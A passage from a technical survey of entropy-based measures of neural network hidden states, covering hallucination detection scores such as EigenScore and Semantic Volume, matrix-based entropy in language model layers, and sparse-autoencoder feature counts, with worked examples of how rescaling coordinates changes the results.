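Multiplying all pixel values by a constant adds the same amount to a cell's entropy and to the background average, so the count stays the same. For layers that compute weighted sums, the subtraction also cancels the effect of the tolerance, because a larger tolerance multiplies every σ by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to BERT, using irrelevant words as the background. In BERT, the subtraction removes the effect of embedding size, which Guan and colleagues had not removed.

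Measuring entropy relative to the background does not remove the effect of unequal stretching. For example, squaring each brightness value stretches the scale three times as much around 0.75 as around 0.25. For a dark bird on a bright background, this lowers the bird's entropy relative to the background by 1.1 in natural units. This change is far larger than the threshold, so the bird's cells could become knowledge points without any change in what the network uses.

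A VGG-16 student, an image network trained to recognize bird species, had on average 43.8 knowledge points on the bird in the first layer measured, compared with 22.5 for a VGG-16 trained without a teacher. Zhang and colleagues repeated the count with thresholds of 0.15 and 0.25, and the student still had far more. Other networks showed smaller differences or none. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network, the student had slightly fewer knowledge points on the bird than the network trained without a teacher in all three layers measured. These exceptions limit the general claim about distillation, but the choice of units doesn't affect it.

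In one comparison, a teacher had fewer knowledge points than its student, 38.8 against 42.7. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's higher background entropy, but a higher background average makes the threshold easier to pass, which by itself would increase the teacher's count. The subtraction also hides any loss that affects the whole image equally, so doubling σ in every cell doesn't change the count.

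### Noise in the hidden state and changes in the prediction

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, built the method into DeepNLPVis, a visual tool for finding errors in text classifiers. Their main question was how much a word's hidden state at a given layer contributes to the final prediction. They define this contribution as the mutual information between the hidden state and the prediction score, but compute something else. They add Gaussian noise to the word's hidden state, with a standard deviation fitted as in Guan and colleagues' method, and record

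(average score with noise − original score) / standard deviation of the score.

This is a standardized change in the prediction and does not include an entropy term. It is less sensitive to the hidden state's scale than the original measure. If the hidden state doubles and the later weights compensate, the fitted noise also doubles, and the score changes as it did before the doubling.

A word's contribution, measured as the average change in the score when noise is added, can still differ greatly from mutual information. If the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, noise raises the score as often as it lowers it. The average change is then zero, so every word appears to contribute nothing, even though the hidden states determine the score completely.

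The sign of the change helps users find errors, and mutual information would not provide it. In one example, a classifier labeled a news item about Google's IPO as science and technology instead of business. The tool showed that the model had treated "google" as a technology word even though "ipo" appeared beside it. A user can check this explanation by changing the words and rerunning the classifier, without estimating mutual information.

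DeepNLPVis also uses Guan and colleagues' original measure to estimate how much information about each input word is in every other word's hidden state. It groups neighbouring words with similar profiles into phrases, such as "a good movie". All the profiles at a layer use the same embeddings, so doubling the scale of the embeddings shifts every entropy by the same amount and leaves the differences between profiles unchanged.

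## Spread of hidden states as a signal of hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or made up as fact. A model that lacks the answer to a question often gives a different one each time, so disagreement among repeated answers is a warning sign. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures this disagreement in the hidden states rather than in the text. Its measure, EigenScore, is close to a differential entropy and so depends on the coordinate system. Scores for different questions can still be compared, because they are all computed at the same layer of the same model and therefore share one coordinate system.

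### How EigenScore works

For each question, the method goes through four steps:

1. Sample K answers from the model. Chen and colleagues use K = 10.
2. Take the hidden state at each answer's last token, in the middle layer. This vector serves as the answer's embedding.
3. Subtract from each embedding the average of its own coordinates, then compute the dot product of every pair of embeddings. The results form a K × K matrix, Σ.
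4. Add a small constant α = 0.001 to each diagonal entry and compute

E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI),

where I is the identity matrix. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how far the embeddings extend along K perpendicular directions. If the answers are similar, one eigenvalue is large and the others are tiny. If they differ, several are large and the score rises.

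Chen and colleagues give examples from LLaMA-7B, with scores computed using base-10 logarithms. When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered "the detroit red wings" ten times. One eigenvalue is 5.2 and the other nine equal α, which gives a score of −2.63. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave seven different answers, including "small intestine", "in the liver" and "fat", and the score is −1.40. The method flags any score above −1.74 as a likely hallucination, so it flags the answers about iron.

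In these examples, the number of eigenvalues above α matches the number of distinct answers. A repeated answer has the same embedding as the first, so it adds no new direction and contributes only log₁₀ 0.001, or −3, to the sum. The choice of α therefore determines how much the sum depends on the number of different wordings, relative to the distances between their embeddings.

### Detection scores

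Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on three models and four question-answering datasets. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares EigenScore with the best of four other methods. In this comparison, an answer counts as correct if its meaning is close enough to that of the reference answer.

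| Dataset | LLaMA-7B: EigenScore / best other | LLaMA-13B: EigenScore / best other | OPT-6.7B: EigenScore / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 80.4 / 74.8 | 79.5 / 74.8 | 76.5 / 71.2 |
| SQuAD | 81.5 / 74.9 | 83.8 / 77.4 | 81.7 / 72.8 |
| Natural Questions | 76.5 / 74.0 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 77.9 / 76.4 |
| TriviaQA | 82.7 / 83.6 | 83.0 / 84.7 | 80.3 / 82.6 |

On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did better than EigenScore. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Chen and colleagues also clipped the most extreme activations while the model generated its answers, and this clipping accounts for 0.6 to 1.2 points of EigenScore's results in the four cases they tested.

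The Stanley Cup example shows a limit of any measure of disagreement. The correct answer was the Montreal Canadiens, but the ten identical wrong answers score −2.63, the same as ten identical correct answers in another example.

### Is the score a differential entropy?

Chen and colleagues state that the log-determinant "represents the differential entropy in the sentence embedding space". Their argument uses the formula for a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with covariance matrix C:

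h = ½ log det C + (d/2) log(2πe).

The second term is the same for every question, so ranking questions by log det C ranks them by entropy. They cite *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator* (2021), in which Zhouyin and Liu proposed a log-determinant with a similar added constant as an estimate of differential entropy.

For EigenScore, the correspondence is only approximate. Embeddings in LLaMA-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so a Gaussian fitted to ten of them would have zero variance in nearly all directions and a differential entropy of minus infinity. The constant α keeps the score finite. Step 3 also subtracts an average over coordinates rather than over answers, so Σ is not the covariance of the answers around their average. The ten embeddings in the Stanley Cup example are identical and have zero covariance, but Σ still has an eigenvalue of 5.2, which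 reflects the size of the shared embedding.

### The same formula as mutual information with noise

There is an exact interpretation that does give α a meaning. Let S be a Gaussian signal with K coordinates and covariance Σ, and let Y be the signal plus independent Gaussian noise of variance α in each coordinate. Y then has covariance Σ + αI. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from that of Y gives

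I(S;Y) = ½ log₂ det(Σ + αI) − (K/2) log₂ α.

The last term is the same for every question when K and α are fixed. The log-determinant is therefore the mutual information between a Gaussian signal and a noisy copy of it, up to that constant and a factor of two. Each eigenvalue μ of Σ contributes ½ log₂(1 + μ/α) bits, which is Shannon's formula for a single noisy neuron.

The signal can also be described in activation space as a random Gaussian mixture of the ten embeddings, with noise of variance α added to every neuron. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) gives the general formula and uses a determinant identity to show that the small and large matrices yield the same mutual information.

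By this formula, the Stanley Cup answers carry 6.2 bits and the iron answers 26.7. Both numbers describe an imaginary signal sent through noise that the researchers chose, and don't measure how much the model knows about hockey or digestion. Reducing α to 0.0001 raises them to 7.8 and about 38 bits, although the answers are the same.

### Halving the activations

As in the ReLU layers discussed earlier, the scale of LLaMA's hidden states is largely arbitrary. Each layer normalizes their size before using them, so halving all the weights that produce them barely changes the model's answers.

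Multiplying all activations by c multiplies Σ by c². If we also multiply α by c², every eigenvalue changes by the same factor and every score changes by 2 log c, so the ranking of questions stays the same. The mutual information also stays the same, because the signal-to-noise ratio hasn't changed.

If α stays fixed, the ranking can change. Chen and colleagues' printed eigenvalues are enough to check this for the iron question and for one about the second book in a fantasy series, to which the model gave six different answers:

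| Activations | α | Iron question | Book question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | −1.40 | −1.41 |
| Halved | 0.00025 | −2.00 | −2.02 |
| Halved | 0.001 | −1.81 | −1.77 |

With α fixed, halving the activations reverses the order of the two scores. Each eigenvalue well above α falls by a factor of about four. The iron question has seven of these and the book question has six, so the iron question's score drops more. Both scores fall below the threshold of −1.74, so the method would no longer flag either answer.

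Stretching some directions more than others can also change the ranking, regardless of α. Suppose the answers to one question vary only along neuron 1, with variance 4, and the answers to another vary only along neuron 2, with variance 9. The second question has the higher score, but doubling neuron 1's activations raises the first question's variance from 4 to 16 and reverses the order.

The effect of the linear map depends on how much it stretches the directions in which the answers vary. Ten answers vary in at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions, and these directions differ from question to question. By contrast, a linear map changes the differential entropy of every full-dimensional distribution by the same amount.

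### Ranking questions within one model

When EigenScore is used as intended, the model, the layer and α stay fixed while the questions vary, so these changes of coordinates don't occur and can't raise one question's score relative to another's. Differential entropy, or a close relative of it, can therefore be adequate for comparing questions. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it tests the relevant claim that more widely spread answers are more likely to be wrong.

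Mutual information would not obviously be better here. The text of an answer determines its embedding, so if different answers have different embeddings, the mutual information between answer and embedding is the discrete entropy of the answers. This entropy counts "small intestine" and "the small intestine" as different answers, just as it does "small intestine" and "fat". EigenScore also uses the distances between embeddings. Semantic entropy, another common method, accounts for meaning by grouping equivalent answers before computing a discrete entropy, so its result depends on how the answers are grouped.

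The scores cannot be used to compare the amount of information in different models. If one model scores −1.40 on a question and another scores −1.81, the second may have given equally varied answers with smaller activations. Researchers also have to set a separate threshold for each model. They can still compare AUROC between models, because it depends only on how the scores rank within each model.

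### Semantic Volume

In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar formula without access to the model's hidden states. They sample 20 answers, embed them with a separate language model and scale each embedding to length 1. They then reduce the embeddings to 20 dimensions and compute the log-determinant of the matrix of their dot products, with a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ in place of α. Because each embedding is scaled to length 1, multiplying all the original embeddings by a constant doesn't change the result, but stretching some directions more than others does.

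On TriviaQA questions answered by Llama-3.2-1B, this score had an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 73.9% for semantic entropy. On SQuAD, with 15 answers per question, the AUROCs were 68.8% and 64.9%. Li and colleagues also used the method to detect ambiguous questions, by measuring the spread of 20 paraphrases of each question. Its accuracy on a balanced dataset was only 58.0%, compared with 57.3% for the best alternative.

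The Semantic Volume paper presents a theorem that Semantic Volume equals the differential entropy of the unscaled embeddings plus a constant, and concludes that the two measures lead to the same decisions. The proof treats the term n log(n/Tr Σ) as a constant, where n is the number of answers and Tr Σ is the total variance of the embeddings. But Tr Σ can differ from question to question. If the embeddings for one question are twice as large as those for another but otherwise identical, their differential entropies differ while their Semantic Volumes are equal. The detection results don't depend on the theorem, so they are still evidence of how well Semantic Volume ranks questions.

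The tiny constant matters more than Li and colleagues suggest, because a log-determinant is most sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues. They call the constant negligible because it is far smaller than the largest eigenvalue. An exact repeat among the answers produces an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁰, which contributes −23 to the log-determinant in natural logarithms. They report that exact repeats were rare in their data.

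### Results on newer models and stricter tests

Many researchers decide which answers are wrong using ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference and tends to mark long answers as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) instead used a language model's judgments, which agreed better with human judgments. With this change, EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 76.3% to 68.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 81.7% to 65.6% for Mistral-7B. EigenScore also correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.83 and 0.89. When the prompts included example answers, the average length of the sampled answers detected errors slightly better than EigenScore on Mistral (71.3% against 69.4%) and slightly worse on Llama (72.1% against 74.7%).

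*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. On question answering, EigenScore averaged between 59% and 64% across four Llama and Qwen models, while perplexity averaged between 67% and 76%. EigenScore did better on some other tasks, reaching 82% on mathematics with Qwen3-14B. The comparison used five answers per question rather than ten, and by default took hidden states from the last layer, where Chen and colleagues had found the method much weaker. It also kept α at 0.001 for all four models. If the models' activations differ in scale, the same α represents a different amount of noise in each, which could explain part of the variation between models.

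Scores for questions on different subjects may not be comparable, even within a single model and layer. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, studied a related score, the log-determinant computed from the hidden states of all the tokens in one response. For large errors, the score's best AUROC across Llama-3.1-8B's layers was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words. When they pooled the three subjects, the best AUROC fell to 0.57, because scores differed more between subjects than between correct and incorrect answers.

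Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each response with copies in which the numerical answer was changed by a few units. They subtracted the copies' average score from the response's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. For small errors in the pooled data, this raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. Rescaling all activations shifts the scores of a response and its copies equally, so the subtraction also removes the effect of units. The method requires suitable altered answers, which are easier to create for numbers than for free text.

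Newer methods handle scale in other ways. *D-Score* (2026) uses ratios between the singular values of the hidden states from a single response, so a common scale factor cancels. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses the number of directions the hidden states effectively occupy, a measure related to the entropy of normalized eigenvalues.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) included Semantic Volume among the baselines in tests on questions with audio and images. One measure of how widely answers spread worked on audio questions, where methods based on agreement ranked wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones. The same measure fell to chance level on questions that combined audio and images. A change of units cannot explain this failure, because all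 the measure's scores on a given dataset came from the same embedding space.

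## Matrix-based entropy and feature counts in language models

EigenScore depends on the units of the activations because it adds up the logarithms of raw eigenvalues. Matrix-based entropy removes the units by dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, then applies the entropy formula to the resulting shares, which add up to 1. A related method counts a network's features from their shares of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder. Both methods measure how evenly a total is divided. Their results are neither entropies nor differential entropies of the activations, because the shares are not the probabilities of hidden states.

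### How matrix-based entropy works

Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, introduced matrix-based entropy to avoid estimating a probability density from samples. They worked directly with the similarities between data points, which they computed with a function called a kernel. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, applied the method to the layers of language models, with the dot product as the kernel. For N hidden states of D activations each, the steps are:

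1. Write the hidden states as the rows of a matrix Z.
2. Compute the Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of hidden states.
3. Find the eigenvalues of K and divide each by their sum. This gives the shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Compute S(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the hidden states along one of a set of perpendicular directions. S is zero if all hidden states lie along one direction, and 3 bits if their squared length is spread evenly over eight of these directions. The maximum of S is the logarithm of N or D, whichever is smaller.

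Skean and colleagues use two versions of matrix-based entropy. Prompt entropy measures how widely the hidden states of all tokens in one text are spread. Dataset entropy averages the hidden states within each text, then measures how widely these averages are spread across texts.

### Which changes of coordinates matter

Doubling every activation multiplies all eigenvalues by four and leaves their shares unchanged, but stretching only some directions changes the shares. For example, the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have two equal eigenvalues and a matrix-based entropy of 1 bit. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold changes the eigenvalues to 100 and 1 and their shares to 0.99 and 0.01, so the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The stretch loses no information, because the next layer's weights could undo it exactly.

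Matrix-based entropy also depends on where the origin is. Adding 10 to every activation in the original example gives (11, 10) and (10, 11). The two hidden states now point in nearly the same direction, and the entropy drops to 0.02 bits. The table compares the three measures. Its entries for differential entropy assume that the hidden states have a density in all D dimensions.

| Change to the hidden states | Differential entropy | Matrix-based entropy | Mutual information with the input |
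|---|---|---|---|
| Double every activation | rises by D bits | same | same |
| Rotate the space | same | same | same |
| Add a constant vector | same | can change | same |
| Stretch one direction tenfold | rises by 3.32 bits | can change | same |

Unequal stretching can change which of two sets of texts has the higher entropy in the same layer. Suppose the eigenvalues along neurons 1 and 2 are 1 and 4 for one set, and 4 and 1 for the other. Both sets have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Doubling neuron 1's activations raises the first set's entropy to 1 bit and lowers the second's to 0.32, while doubling neuron 2's does the opposite. A linear map adds the same amount to both differential entropies, so it preserves their order. Matrix-based entropy is therefore more reliable than differential entropy under a change of units, but less reliable under other linear maps.

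Matrix-based entropy is unaffected by a change of units only with some kernels. A Gaussian kernel compares the distance between two points with a chosen width. Two points one width apart have a matrix-based entropy of 0.72 bits, and doubling their coordinates with the width fixed raises it to 0.99 bits. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues called the choice of kernel key. Skean and colleagues chose the dot product because other research suggests that language models represent concepts such as truth and parts of speech as directions.

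### Middle layers and embedding tasks

To find which layer of a language model gives the most useful text embeddings, Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classifying texts, grouping them by topic and judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, a bidirectional transformer; and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

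In nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. These scores do not depend on any measure of entropy.

In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, a pattern called a compression valley. Entropy stays high throughout BERT, and in Mamba it varies less across layers than in Pythia. The valley is deeper in larger Pythia models and deepens during training. Skean and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict the next token filter out unneeded detail in their middle layers, while BERT has access to the whole text at once and so needs to discard less.

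The rise in prompt entropy after the valley shows that this measure does not track information about the text. By the data processing inequality, a transformer's hidden states at all positions, taken together, cannot regain information that an earlier layer lost. Prompt entropy covers all positions, so its rise must come from a change in how the hidden states are arranged. The earlier fall could have the same cause.

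Skean and colleagues also compared their measures with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. All the measures were strongly related to the scores, and layers with lower entropy tended to score higher, but entropy was not among the three strongest predictors. All the data points are layers of one model, so if scores peak in the middle of the network for an unrelated reason, any measure that peaks or dips there will correlate with them.

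### An upper bound on mutual information?

Skean and colleagues connect matrix-based entropy to mutual information through a theorem:

log N − InfoNCE ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z).

Here InfoNCE is the training loss, so the left side is the InfoNCE estimate of mutual information. They describe H(Z) as "interpretable as matrix-based entropy at the dataset level" and conclude that reducing the InfoNCE loss leads to representations with higher entropy.

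The second inequality holds for discrete entropy, because I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) and H(Z|X) is never negative, but it fails for matrix-based entropy. Suppose four equally likely inputs produce the hidden states (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). Each hidden state identifies its input, so the mutual information is 2 bits. But all four lie on one line through the origin, so the Gram matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue and the matrix-based entropy is zero. With N equally likely inputs mapped to distinct points on the line, the mutual information is log₂ N and the matrix-based entropy is still zero.

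The inequality is reversed whenever N equally likely inputs have N different hidden states. The mutual information is then log₂ N, and the Gram matrix has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so its entropy is at most log₂ N. The two are equal only if the hidden states are all perpendicular and equally long. In the small tanh network from 2017, for example, a layer of two neurons has 12 bits of mutual information with the input, but its matrix-based entropy cannot exceed 1 bit.

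The proof in the appendix adds no condition that would rule out these cases. It assumes a discrete input and uses the ordinary entropy of Z, which the appendix describes as "analogous to" dataset entropy. The conclusion about InfoNCE also fails. If N hidden states are evenly spaced around a circle, a critic that compares directions finely enough can match each one to its input, which brings the InfoNCE estimate close to log N, but the matrix-based entropy is 1 bit however large N is.

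### One very long token

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley to the first token of the text. In many language models, a few of this token's activations, called massive activations, become enormous in the middle layers, and its hidden state grows far longer than those of the other tokens.

Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the largest eigenvalue is at least M, so its share of the total is at least M/(M + R). Their full bound is slightly higher if other tokens point in a similar direction. When M is much larger than R, this share is close to 1, so the entropy is close to zero.

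If a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states are perpendicular and equally long, its prompt entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Making the first hidden state 100 times as long lowers the entropy to 0.14 bits, and making it 1,000 times as long lowers the entropy to 0.002 bits. The other 99 hidden states do not change, and their entropy without the first token is still 6.63 bits.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Entropy fell below 0.5 bits in the layers where the first token's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Changes in length and entropy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance in length arose differently, with the first token long from the start and the other tokens becoming shorter.

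They also intervened in the models. The massive activations come from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token. This kept the length of that token's activation vector within a factor of two of the others, and entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive activations in several stages. Removing one stage weakened the entropy valley, and removing all of them eliminated it.

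These experiments are good evidence that massive activations cause the drop in entropy in these models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose that models use massive activations to compress information, but the entropy measurements do not show this. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the first token is always the same start marker, its hidden state is the same for every text, so it holds no information about the text. The drop in entropy then mainly reflects the length of a constant vector.

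The next layer does not receive the difference in length either, because transformers normalize each token's hidden state before processing it. This fits a result from Skean and colleagues, who measured entropy at several points within each layer. They found only mild compression before the layer's output was added to the running hidden state, and a marked drop in entropy afterward.

Researchers still interpret the valley as a loss of capacity. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), which studies models with narrower middle layers, reports near-zero entropy in the middle of an ordinary transformer and concludes that token representations have collapsed into a "highly degenerate, low-rank subspace". Before drawing this conclusion, researchers should remove the token with the longest activation vector and recompute the entropy.

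### Reading a low-entropy layer

In *The Router Within*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the longest token and still found a valley in the entropy. They were studying how an AI agent could use the hidden states of its own language model, Qwen3-32B, to find the right document in a large library of instructions. Across 500 of these documents, the median entropy fell from 4.01 to 1.83 in a single layer and reached its minimum at layer 44 of 64. So the first token does not explain the whole valley in this model, although other long tokens might contribute.

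They then trained two linear maps to match tasks with documents at each of six depths, and layer 44 gave the best results. But when they compared averaged hidden states by the angle between them, without training, layer 44 was the second-worst of 34 depths. The correct document was among the top 20 about 50% of the time, compared with 92% at layer 60.

Layer 44 thus contained the information the task required, but simply comparing angles could not reveal it. A trained linear map can shrink the dominant directions and enlarge the others, and this kind of stretching changes matrix-based entropy. The low entropy was useful as a warning about raw angles, but it did not show that information was missing.

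This result also complicates the explanation of why middle layers do well on embedding tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger models and again found the best scores between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, where entropy was lowest. But low entropy cannot be enough for a good embedding, since the same layer of Qwen3-32B gave excellent embeddings with one method of reading it and poor ones with another.

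### Choosing layers for faster text generation

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses matrix-based entropy to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The EAGLE3 method gives the draft model hidden states from three layers of the large model, chosen by position: one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end. Goel and colleagues instead searched for the three layers whose combined hidden states had the highest entropy.

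For Qwen3-4B, the search selected layers 5, 23 and 35, which had an entropy of 0.627, compared with 0.441 for EAGLE3's default layers. With the selected layers, the large model accepted 1.6 to 2.2% more tokens per step. A single high-entropy layer did at least as well on average as EAGLE3's three layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layers also had higher entropy than the default layers (0.910 compared with 0.687), but the number of accepted tokens fell by 1.0% on average. Goel and colleagues suggest that the choice matters less for this model because its layers are so similar.

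Concatenating two layers' hidden states adds their Gram matrices, so the layer with larger activations counts for more, and the entropy again depends on scale. Suppose one layer gives two tokens perpendicular hidden states of length 1, and another gives both tokens the same hidden state, also of length 1. The combined entropy is 0.81 bits. Multiplying the second layer's activations by 10 lowers it to 0.05 bits, although the draft model could undo this scaling by adjusting its weights. Scaling each layer to the same total squared length before combining them would remove this effect.

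The method's purpose in this application is to increase the number of accepted tokens, so it does not need to measure information in Shannon's sense. Using entropy as a guide modestly increases that number for one model but does not increase it for the other.

### Sparse autoencoders and effective features

Matrix-based entropy cannot count more directions than a layer has neurons. Many interpretability researchers think that layers represent more features than they have neurons, where a feature is a property of the input such as "this text is in French". According to this hypothesis, called superposition, features share neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. This works if few features are active at the same time, because they then interfere little with each other.

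A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. It is a small network that turns a hidden state z into a longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then reconstructs z from the list:

a = ReLU(Wz + b),  ẑ = Σ aᵢdᵢ.

Each feature i has an activation aᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimizes

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages the autoencoder from using more activation than it needs.

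Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used these activations to count features. They add up each feature's activation over many samples and divide by the total for all features, which gives a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 100 if 100 features have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one feature has nearly all of it. Ecologists use the same formula to express the diversity of an ecosystem as an effective number of species. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition.

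F describes how evenly activation is divided among the autoencoder's features, not how much information the features carry. They describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, and base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, but the theorem concerns the bits needed to identify outcomes drawn from a distribution, and the shares do not describe such draws. Two independent features with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give F = 1.38, yet a linear code still needs two neurons to represent them without interference. Two features that always have the same activation give F = 2, although one neuron could represent both.

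### Rescaling a single feature

If two features have equal total activation, F = 2. Multiplying the first feature's encoder weights and bias by 9 makes its activation nine times as large, and dividing its decoder vector by 9 compensates for this. The features' shares of total activation are now 0.9 and 0.1, so F falls to 1.38 even though the autoencoder reconstructs every hidden state exactly as before.

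The sparsity penalty discourages this change because larger activations increase the penalty. But the reverse change, halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder vector, lowers the penalty without affecting the reconstruction. The penalty alone would therefore push activations towards zero and decoder vectors towards infinite length.

Bereska and colleagues prevent this rescaling by tying the weights, so that each feature uses the same vector for encoding and decoding. Making this vector nine times as long makes the feature's contribution to the reconstruction 81 times as large, which sharply increases the error. For a single feature without a bias or penalty, the length that minimizes the error is exactly 1. Fixing the length of every decoder vector also prevents the rescaling.

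Neither solution makes the count independent of the activations' coordinates. Stretching one direction of the hidden states ninefold, and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate, makes the feature along that direction nine times as active. This can again reduce the count from 2 to 1.38, this time with tied weights.

Even a change of units can matter if researchers train a new autoencoder afterwards. Doubling the hidden states quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so leaving λ unchanged has the same effect as halving it in the original units. Scaling all hidden states to a standard average size before training would avoid this.

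### Counts in toy models and real networks

Bereska and colleagues first tested their measure on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 known features into five neurons. They computed a reference count from each network's weights, which show how strongly the features overlap. They then trained autoencoders with 40 features on the activations alone. The counts from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference counts.

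This shows that the autoencoder can recover differences in superposition between simple networks. It doesn't show that the absolute counts are right, because a method that always gave twice the reference count would also correlate perfectly with it. The toy networks also satisfy the method's main assumption, that features are directions that add together.

The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, Bereska and colleagues varied the number of available features from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With λ of at least 0.1, the count levelled off. With λ = 0.01, it kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into finer ones, and with λ = 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely. They therefore recommend comparing counts only between autoencoders with the same settings, and describe the measure as "comparative rather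 than absolute".

The feature counts for the language model Pythia-70M come from autoencoders that other researchers had trained, so the protection that tied weights provide applies only if those autoencoders also tied their weights or fixed the length of their decoder vectors. The count rises in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again before a final drop. The highest count is in an early MLP, but the paper gives two values for it, 5,600 effective features in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. The layer has 512 neurons, so either number would mean substantial superposition if taken literally.

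The main experiment tested adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. According to one hypothesis, superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes, so this training should reduce the number of features. The results depended on the task and the size of the network. In image classifiers, the feature count rose to as much as double with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Larger networks tended to gain features, while small ones tended to lose them.

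All the autoencoders in this experiment had λ = 0.1 and four times as many features as neurons, which makes the comparison fairer. But adversarial training may change the size of the activations. If it makes them smaller and nobody corrects for this, the same λ penalizes them more heavily and can lower the feature count. Repeating the measurement on activations scaled to the same average size would test whether this happened. Until then, the results are reasonable evidence against a universal fall in the number of features, but weaker evidence for the size of each change.

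## Hidden states turned into discrete codes

Researchers can avoid differential entropy by replacing each hidden state with a code, which is a symbol from a finite list, and computing discrete entropies from the codes. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) did this for dozens of language models in *Learning Is Forgetting*, mainly because differential entropy has no upper or lower limit and changes under linear maps. Their method gives a genuine mutual information, but it measures only the information that the codes preserve. That can be much less than the hidden state holds, and it still depends on the coordinates in which the researcher defines the codes.

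### Assigning hidden states to 100 directions

The method, called soft entropy, comes from a doctoral thesis by Conklin (2025), *Information Structure in Mappings*. For one layer of a model, the steps are:

1. Divide each hidden state by its length, so that it lies on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Draw 100 random directions, distributed uniformly over the sphere.
3. Compute the cosine between the hidden state and each direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
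4. Divide the cosines by a number ε, the temperature, and apply a softmax, which turns them into probabilities: qᵢ = exp(cosᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cosⱼ/ε).
5. Average these probabilities over all token positions in a sample of text, and compute the entropy of the result.
6. Repeat step 5 for each input token separately, using only the positions where that token occurs. Average these entropies, weighted by how common each token is, and subtract the average from the entropy in step 5.

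Conklin and colleagues divide the difference by log 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average it over the layers.

The temperature ε matters because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. In the 5,120-dimensional space of OLMo2 32B's hidden states, their cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.014, so at a high temperature every hidden state would get almost the same probabilities. Conklin and colleagues set ε close to 1/√(2d ln n) for d dimensions and n directions, which is about 0.0046 here. Most of a typical hidden state's probability then falls on a handful of directions, whatever the number of dimensions. The thesis had used a fixed value, equivalent to ε = 0.01, which Conklin chose after tests on reference distributions.

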